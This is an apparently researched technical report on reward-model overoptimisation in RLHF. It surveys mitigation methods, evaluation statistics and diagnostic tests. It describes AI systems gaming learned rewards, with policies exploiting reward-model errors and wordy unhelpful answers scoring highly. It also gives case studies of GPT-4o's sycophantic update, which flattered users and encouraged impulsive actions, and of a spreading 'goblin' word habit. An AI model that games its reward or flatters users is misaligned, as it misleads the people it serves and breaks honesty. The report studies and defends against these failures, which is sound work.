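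| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty only | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% as N grew.

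On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most typical response without using the reward model (last row) worked better than combining typicality with the reward model. Some of the combined method's benefit may therefore come from typical answers being correct more often, rather than from correcting the reward model's mistakes. That part of the benefit would not carry over to tasks where the best answer is unusual.

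The choice of features also affects accuracy. When the small network instead learned to predict a random network's output, the best final accuracy on GSM8K across the penalty weights tested was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own features.

### Doubting the direction of an update

GRPO-style training makes a response more probable if its score is above its group's average and less probable if it is below. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the most damaging reward errors are those that reverse the direction of this change. Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how easily a small change to the reward model would cause such a reversal.

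Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of features in their last layer. Let A be a response's score minus the group average, and let v be the distance between its features and the group's average features. The smallest change to the weights that can reverse the sign of A has length

Δ = |A|/v.

If the reward model's weights could be wrong by up to u, the worst case multiplies A by 1 − u/Δ, where A is a response's score relative to the average and Δ is the size of A divided by the response's feature distance. For example, two responses that both score 0.5 above average, with feature distances of 1 and 5, have Δ values of 0.5 and 0.1. With u = 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its usual update. The multiplier for the second is −1, so training lowers its probability instead of raising it. The method chooses u so that a fixed fraction of responses in each batch have their updates reversed.

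The researchers compared SignCert-PO with uncorrected GRPO, a variance-penalised ensemble of three smaller reward models, and two other published methods, AdvPO and BSPO. The table shows win rates against reference answers, as judged by a gold reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Task and policy | Before training | No correction | Ensemble | Better of AdvPO and BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
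| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

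SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and took no longer than uncorrected training. Several margins are small, and some of the other methods' results come from a single run. The researchers also chose every method's hyperparameters by the judge's win rate, which a developer without a gold reward model could not do.

The ensemble did worse than no correction in all four summarisation settings but better in both instruction settings, which use the same dataset as the original ensemble experiments. Splitting a fixed number of parameters among three reward models makes each one weaker, which may outweigh the benefit of knowing where they disagree. But on summaries with Pythia 1B, making the ensemble's reward models larger did not help either.

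For Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO kept the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries near 60%, whereas accuracy fell towards 50% without a correction. Even at its best point, the uncorrected run had a lower gold score than SignCert-PO. The gains were largest when the reward model was trained on relatively few comparisons.

A large Δ means the direction of an update is stable, but that direction may still be wrong. If a reward model has firmly learned to prefer long answers, small changes to its weights won't reverse that preference. The method also ignores errors in the size of a score, although one badly overrated response can raise the group average enough to reverse the updates for the others.

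### Why a χ² penalty limits reward-model error

Stronger regularisation doesn't require an estimate of each response's uncertainty. It makes large increases in probability expensive, whatever their cause. The χ² divergence is half the average squared difference between the probability ratio and 1:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ_y π_ref(y|x) [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1]² = ½ (C² − 1).

Limiting it therefore limits both C and the bound C·ε on the mean error. However, C can be very large even when the KL divergence is small.

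The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̂/β). With the χ² penalty, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a factor that is linear in the reward:

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = max(0, (r̂(x,y) − θ)/β),

where θ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The choice between a KL and a χ² penalty matters when training must respond to small reward gaps without overreacting to large, erroneous ones. Suppose one prompt has two equally likely answers with scores of 0.5 and 0.6, and the developer wants the better one 90% of the time. This requires β = 0.0455 with a KL penalty and β = 0.0625 with a χ² penalty. On a second prompt, nearly all responses score 0, but the reward model wrongly gives a score of 1 to a response that the reference policy produces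 once in a million times. With these settings, the KL-regularised policy multiplies that response's odds by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and produces it almost every time. The χ²-regularised policy multiplies its probability by 17, to about 17 in a million.

The drawback is again that the χ²-regularised policy would almost never give the one-in-a-million response, even if it really were the best.

A regulariser that doesn't depend on the reference policy offers much less protection against overoptimisation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The paper tested this on Pythia models of three sizes, trained to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate where KL-regularised training works well, all three overoptimised, whatever the size of the bonus.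 The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimised at much lower learning rates, and never beat the model it started from.

Lower learning rates stabilised the 1-billion-parameter model, but it performed about as well without the entropy bonus. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that overoptimised. This makes sense because a policy can increase its entropy by moving probability to strange responses, where the reward model is least accurate. The results come from single runs on one task.

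### InferenceTimePessimism, step by step

InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm from Huang and colleagues, draws responses from the χ²-regularised policy without training a network. For rewards between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the θ for which the average of max(0, (r̂ − θ)/β) over the N responses is 1. This average estimates the sum of the policy's probabilities.
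3. Give each response the weight max(0, (r̂ − θ)/β), and calculate the largest weight that any response could have, (1 − θ)/β.
4. Go through a set of draws in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by that largest weight. Return the first accepted response, or one more draw from the reference policy if none is accepted.

Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and β = 0.2. Then θ is 0.4, and the weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. Dividing each weight by 3, the largest possible weight, gives acceptance probabilities of 0, 17%, 33% and 83%. Best-of-N would always return the response that scored 0.9. InferenceTimePessimism returns it most often, but sometimes returns the second or third response in case the top score is a mistake.

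Larger N makes this procedure a better approximation of the same policy, so β alone controls how much the algorithm trusts the reward model. In best-of-N, N does both jobs. The regret of InferenceTimePessimism against a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C is at most a constant times

C·ε + β C² + ε²/β.

Setting β too high loses too much reward, while setting it too low makes the method rely too heavily on the reward model. The best choice is β = ε/C, which makes all three terms equal to C·ε. With C² = 16 and ε = 0.01, as in the earlier best-of-N table, the terms add up to a bound of 0.12, compared with 0.37 for best-of-N at its best N. Both figures are calculated with the unknown constants set to 1. The bound stays at 0.12 as N increases, whereas the best-of-N bound keeps growing.

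This requires N to be at least about 1/β (400 here) times a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL-regularised policy in the same way can take about exp(1/β) draws. In practice, developers don't know ε or C, so they have to find β by testing.

On GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism helped mainly with weak reward models. The next table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, on two other question sets. Best-of-N used N = 8,192.

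| Reward model | MMLU, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −0.7 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 14.3 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 24.5 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 21.1 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

Each figure has an uncertainty of about 4 to 6 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but kept N fixed for best-of-N, which might have done better with fewer draws. The clearest benefit is that pessimism protects against choosing too large an N. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too conservative, because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to have misjudged them.

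### Labelling the current policy's responses

New labels can remove reward errors, whereas pessimism and regularisation only limit the damage they do. In iterated RLHF, people label responses from the newly trained policy, and the developer retrains the reward model and then the policy. The labelled responses now resemble the responses that training has made more common, so C starts the new round near 1.

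In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold reward model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The best procedure trained each new reward model on all the labels so far and restarted the policy from the reference policy.

In the first round, overoptimisation pushed the gold score below zero at KL divergences above about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at these divergences for every way of combining the labels, provided the policy restarted from the reference. The gap between the learned and gold rewards narrowed with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every version.

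The best procedure used four times as many labels in the last round as in the first, so part of its gain came from having more data. But training only on the latest 1,000 pairs also gave a large improvement over the first round, which used the same number of labels, so it also matters which pairs are labelled.

Continuing from the previous round's policy instead of restarting worked worst. An overoptimised policy was hard to repair, even with a better reward model. Training had reduced the variety of its responses, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old and new policies worked better, but it didn't repair badly overoptimised runs. Restarting is safer, though it discards whatever the previous round achieved.

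These are small models with consistent artificial labels. With human annotators, new rounds of labelling would correct chance errors but repeat any bias the annotators share. If they favour flattery, for example, each round gives the reward model more examples of flattery being preferred.

### Reweighting the old labels

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They multiply each pair's loss by how much more likely the current policy is than the reference policy to produce both responses:

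w = [π(y_w|x) π(y_l|x)] / [π_ref(y_w|x) π_ref(y_l|x)].

In the three-answer example, full optimisation against the faulty reward makes C 3.2 times as likely and A less than half as likely. A comparison of B with C then gets a weight of 3.7, and a comparison of A with B gets 0.5. These weights focus the new reward model on the responses that the policy now gives.

Like VRPO, reweighting assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the true reward. The best fit then depends on which responses the model learns from, so a model fitted to the reference policy's responses is wrong for the current policy, even with unlimited labels. If the model can represent the true reward, fitting with or without weights has the same target, and the weights only add noise. The paper's bound on the error from finite data is proportional to the largest weight, which can be enormous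 for long responses. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of response missing from the labelled data.

On Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, the method won 73.6% of comparisons after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for PPO and 43.7% for DPO. It also beat the uncorrected baseline with all three other policies tested on that task. The baseline was PPO for two of them and GRPO for the largest.

It is doubtful how much of this comes from reweighting. To control the noise, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 10²⁰ into 1.05, so the reweighted labels count almost equally. The method also replaces the KL penalty's reference policy with the latest policy at each round, and a separate test measured the effect of that change alone.

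| Version (single runs, Pythia 1B) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a new KL reference each round | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from the new KL reference. This agrees with later experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where resetting the reference raised the win rate without changing the reward model. The remaining one to four points are close to the variation between repeated runs, so they are weak evidence that the reweighting helped.

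### Does online learning need optimism or pessimism?

If a policy that learns from new labels follows its current reward estimates too closely, it may never try a response whose reward is underestimated, and so never correct the estimate. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which overestimates uncertain rewards so that the policy tries those responses. When the dataset is fixed, the usual remedy is pessimism, which underestimates uncertain rewards.

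*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that a KL penalty can make optimistic and pessimistic reward estimates unnecessary. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, gets a preference label, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and adopts the policy that is optimal for the new estimate. "Greedy" here means using the reward estimate without adjusting it for uncertainty, and the policy itself remains random.

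The total shortfall over k rounds grows in proportion to log k, the same order as the best results for optimism. Without a KL penalty, the usual rate is √k. For 10,000 rounds, log k is 9.2 and √k is 100. The proof assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates the algorithm considers.

The KL penalty helps because it keeps the policy from giving zero probability to any response that the reference policy can give. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response at least exp(−1/β) and at most exp(1/β) times its reference probability. The algorithm therefore keeps sampling all these responses, and the labels it collects eventually correct any error in the reward model.

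The bound includes a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and nearly 500 million for β = 0.05, a common setting in language-model experiments. The bound is therefore not very informative about training with such a weak penalty. In the paper's simulations, with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling did nearly as well as optimism. The paper also proves a similar result for fixed datasets, provided the data cover every response that the reference policy might produce.

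### Combining the methods

Most of the successful experiments combine methods. Ensembles needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimisation under PPO. SignCert-PO needed one too, and with β = 0.001 its gold score collapsed just as it did without the correction. Wolf and colleagues tried ensembles within iterated RLHF, combining the reward models from all the rounds so far. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using either the mean or the minimum score did nearly as well as retraining on all the labels.

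Pessimism can also make new labels less useful. A pessimistic policy avoids responses about which the reward model is uncertain, so those responses rarely appear among the newly labelled pairs, and the uncertainty remains. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found in experiments with reasoning models that conservative offline training could amplify reward hacking once online training began, contrary to the common assumption that a more conservative policy is a safer starting point.

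## How can one tell which error is responsible in a real training run?

A training log records the learned reward and the KL divergence but not the true reward, so a developer can't tell from the log why a run went badly. They can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Warning sign | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge: learned reward, then people | The responses | Learned reward rises during training while people's ratings fall | Reward model |
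| The random seed or the training prompts | The reward model and settings | Results differ by more than the evaluation's own noise | Sampling |
| The method: trained policy, then best-of-N | The reward model, test prompts and KL divergence | Best-of-N gets a higher learned reward | Optimiser |

Each test compares measured scores, so the developer first needs to know how large a difference chance could produce.

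### Error bars on a win rate

Suppose people compare the trained policy's answer with the reference policy's on n prompts, and the trained policy wins a share p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as √(p(1−p)/n). With 1,000 prompts and a win rate of 55%, this is 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 points, on each side, so the true win rate could plausibly be from 52% to 58%. Narrowing the margin to ±1 point would take about 9,500 prompts.

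Comparing two policies is harder because both scores are noisy. If each score has a margin of 3.1 points on separate prompts, the difference has a margin of 4.4. Testing both policies on the same prompts reduces this margin, because some prompts are easier for both. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference falls to 3.1.

The formula assumes independent prompts. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The same problem arises when many test prompts come from one conversation.

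*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to sampling the model's answers. If every checkpoint is scored on the same questions, the score curve shows only the sampling noise, so a smooth curve can still be misleading. But sampling noise is often the larger of the two in paired comparisons, and averaging reduces it. In one comparison of two training runs, evaluated on 500 programming tasks, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

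An AI judge adds errors that more prompts don't remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) scored chatbot comparisons with three judges and five wordings of the instructions. With 2,000 comparisons but only one judge and one wording, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and wordings 78% of the time. Adding comparisons lowered this percentage, because the interval narrowed around the average from one judge and one wording.

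A judge's mistakes also bias the win rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out. If a judge is right 80% of the time whichever answer is better, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%. The developer can estimate the judge's accuracy from a set of human labels, then solve for the true rate: (0.56 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.60. With 1,000 prompts, the correction widens the margin of error from 3.1 to 5.1 percentage points, before allowing for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

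### Learned reward against fresh judgements

To test the reward model, a developer saves several checkpoints, generates answers to new prompts with each, and asks people to compare these answers with the reference policy's. The reward model scores the same answers. If its scores keep rising over successive checkpoints while the human win rate falls, the reward model is overrating the answers that training has made common.

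Both measurements should use new prompts. If the learned reward rises on the training prompts but not on new ones, the policy has overfitted to the training prompts, and the reward model may not be at fault.

When the win rate falls, training a second reward model on half the labels helps to show whether the first had too few labels or can't represent what people want. If the second model does clearly worse, more labels will probably help. If it does equally well, the remaining error is probably there because the reward model can't represent what people want or lacks labels on the kinds of answers the policy now gives.

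A rising win rate doesn't rule out reward-model error, because a better reward model might have raised it further. If the judges share a bias with the people who labelled the training data, the reward-model score and the win rate can both rise while the answers get worse.

An easier way to check for reward-model error is to compare several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, which differed only in their random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining seeds picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. They disagreed more as RLHF went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Growing disagreement is evidence of reward-model error, but agreement is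 only weak evidence against it, because in some cases every reward model gave a high score to the same wordy, unhelpful answer.

### Repeated runs and new prompts

A developer can test for sampling error by repeating the run with different random seeds, and then with a different subset of prompts. The second test is needed because runs on the same prompts can agree closely and still share the error from an unrepresentative set of prompts.

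Recent experiments show how much results can vary with the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three supervised fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Changing the seed moved the scores more than any change the researchers made to the data or training recipe. Other measures barely changed, including the share of reasoning written in Greek, which was 100% in every run. In *QLPO* (2026), a new training method reached 69.0% accuracy on one model and ordinary GRPO reached 68.7%, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5 across three seeds. That difference could easily be chance, but the new method also shortened the answers by 27%, and this reduction held across seeds.

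Three runs give only a rough idea of how much results vary between seeds. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, with average accuracies of 69.58% and 67.47% over three seeds and standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08. The gap is 3.3 standard errors, which would be convincing with many runs. With three runs each, it passes the 5% significance threshold of about 2.8 for a t-test that assumes equal spreads. But the spreads are very unequal, and the gap falls short of the threshold of about 4.1 for Welch's t-test, which allows for that. The method with the higher average led in all three runs, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

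Results can vary between seeds because each update samples too few responses, but also because the seed affects the order of the data and small early differences can send an optimiser towards different policies. Quadrupling the number of responses per update helps to distinguish these causes. If sampling noise is the main one, the spread between runs should roughly halve.

### Best-of-N at the same KL divergence

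To test the optimiser, a developer measures the trained policy's KL divergence on new prompts, chooses the N that gives best-of-N the same divergence, and compares the mean learned rewards of the policy and best-of-N. A divergence of 3.6 nats corresponds to N = 100. If best-of-N scores higher, training failed to find a policy that is better under that reward model at the same divergence.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the usual formula for best-of-N's KL divergence gives an upper bound. Using it to match best-of-N to a trained policy therefore puts best-of-N at a disadvantage, so the result is more convincing if best-of-N wins. The test is impractical at large divergences, since matching a policy at 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion responses per prompt.

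If the trained policy and best-of-N reach the same reward, optimisation error is still possible, because the guarantee Sriraman and Block prove for best-of-N concerns win rate, not expected reward. If best-of-N scores higher, further tests can help show why training fell short. Continuing the run tests whether it took too few steps, and a larger batch tests whether its gradients were too noisy. To test whether the network can represent the better policy, the developer can fine-tune it to imitate best-of-N's answers and check whether it reaches the same reward as best-of-N.

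Best-of-N may also have a higher learned reward without giving better answers. A result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues makes it possible to check this before training. Let s be any score of a response, such as a human rating, and let π̃ be the best policy for the learned reward. On a single prompt, the change in the average of s from perfect optimisation is

E_π̃[s] − E_ref[s] = Cov_ref( s, exp(r̂/β)/Z ).

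The right-hand side can be estimated using only responses from the reference policy. The formula holds because π̃ gives each response exp(r̂/β)/Z times its reference probability, and this factor averages to 1 under the reference policy.

In the three-answer example, where the reward model overrates C, the formula predicts that the learned reward will rise by 0.50 and the true reward will fall by 0.15, which a better optimiser could not fix. When β is small, a few responses carry most of the weight, and human ratings are most useful on those responses.

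### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Many teams choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, which costs far less than a training run. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick one good response out of four. They also used each of 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling with the same language model. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result on seven tests of mathematics, coding and other skills.

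The benchmark was much worse at predicting PPO results. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model against 17 of the reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to policies of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse. They had started from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results, and advise teams to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

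Later work finds similarly weak links. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and measured the gain with a separate gold reward model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Two of these scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The learned reward rose during training with both, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed.

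| Source | What accuracy was compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 results | 0.87 |
| Shang and colleagues | Gain in gold score after reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | Average test results after RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 |

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts how well it will work for best-of-N sampling better than how well it will work for policy training. Accuracy and best-of-N depend only on how the reward model ranks answers, whereas policy training also depends on the distances between scores. Training also moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the benchmark.

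Some ranking mistakes also matter less than others. Suppose the policy's average score on a prompt is 0.5, and the reward model gives 0.1 to a good answer and 0.3 to a bad one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but training will generally make both answers less likely. Shang and colleagues therefore ignore mistakes where the bad answer scores below the policy's average. This version of accuracy usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4.

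Lai and colleagues instead counted a choice as correct only if the stated reasons matched those of a reference judge. On one benchmark, the collapsed policy's reward model had the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other reward model. The stricter score correlated with training results at 0.92 to 0.96. That correlation comes from only a handful of reward models, some of which the researchers had trained to improve on this measure, so it may be weaker elsewhere.

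The most direct improvement is to measure accuracy on the policy's own responses. In the earlier experiments by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback was much less accurate on the policy's responses than on pairs from that dataset. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model trained on the policy's own responses produced a policy with a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for one trained on a stronger model's responses. Training on both raised the win rate to 30.7% but didn't improve results on a medical benchmark, which the researchers took as a sign that the extra data taught superficial features.

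A developer can estimate the reward model's accuracy on the current policy by having people label pairs of the policy's responses to 500 prompts. If the accuracy is 60%, the estimate will be within about 4 points. The developer needs to repeat the measurement as training changes the policy.

### The sycophancy rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about 24 hours.

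OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

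Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points higher on user ratings. With all the weight on the main reward, training favours the honest answer. Moving 40% of the weight to user ratings gives the flattering answer an advantage of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression.

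The flattery was due to reward-model error, mainly misspecification. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer at the time, and more ratings would only have measured that more precisely. A better optimiser would probably have produced more flattery. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish runs that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much of the flattery was due to user ratings.

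The case also shows a weakness in testing the learned reward against fresh human judgements. The trial users provided fresh judgements, but their standard was much the same as the new reward's. The expert testers noticed a problem because they applied a different standard.

### The goblin metaphors

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this didn't look alarming at first, but a larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to an investigation.

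The goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

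Training applied that reward only when the model was given the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Fine-tuning data can include a model's earlier outputs, so a habit can pass from one round of training to the next.

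OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction against the habit.

The habit began as reward-model error, because a preference that appears in three quarters of datasets is too consistent to come from a few unlucky samples. Its spread to other personalities is a different error. For each prompt, the best policy under a KL-regularised objective depends only on the rewards for that prompt, so a reward given only with the Nerdy instructions shouldn't change answers without them. The trained network used the same parameters with and without the instructions and failed to separate the two cases, which is optimisation error or a limit on what the network can represent. Reusing the outputs then put the habit into the next reference policy,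 where a KL penalty would help to preserve it.

OpenAI's comparison of outputs for the same task tests the reward model with little effort and no human ratings. But someone must first suspect a particular word or style, which in this case users and staff had noticed.

### Choosing what to pay for next

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a team has trained a policy with 100,000 preference labels. It can afford to double the number of labels, responses per prompt or training steps, each at the same cost. People compare every version below with the reference policy on 4,000 new prompts. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the difference between two win rates has a margin of about 2.2 points, or less if results are paired by prompt.

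| Version | Mean learned reward | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, 3.6 nats | 1.3 | 55% |
| Same run at half the steps | 1.1 | 55% |
| New seed and new training prompts | 1.3 | 54% |
| Best-of-100, same KL divergence | 1.6 | 56% |
| Best-of-100, reward model trained on half the labels | Different scale | 52% |

The optimiser falls short on the learned reward by 0.3, but closing that gap would raise the human win rate by only about 1 point, which is within the margin of error. The second half of training raised the learned reward without improving the win rate, so more steps seem unlikely to be worthwhile. The repeated run gave nearly the same result, so there is little sign that more responses would help.

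Doubling the number of labels, M, from 50,000 to 100,000 made the largest difference, raising best-of-100's win rate by 4 points. The next doubling should add about 2 points if the loss from reward-model error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, or about 2.8 if it shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. The team should therefore buy more labels, preferably on the current policy's responses, and could then raise its KL budget by about 0.7 nats under the earlier rule.

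The tests took 20,000 human comparisons, so they are worth running only before a large purchase. The team can then add those comparisons to its training data, as long as it uses new prompts for the next evaluation.

Other results would have changed the decision. If best-of-100 had won 62% of comparisons, the team should have spent the money on the optimiser, after a short trial to choose between more steps and more responses. If repeated runs had differed by 5 points, it should have spent the money on more prompts or responses, depending on their relative costs. If halving the labels had made no difference but expert reviewers had still found the answers worse, the team should have changed its labelling instructions or annotators before buying more labels.
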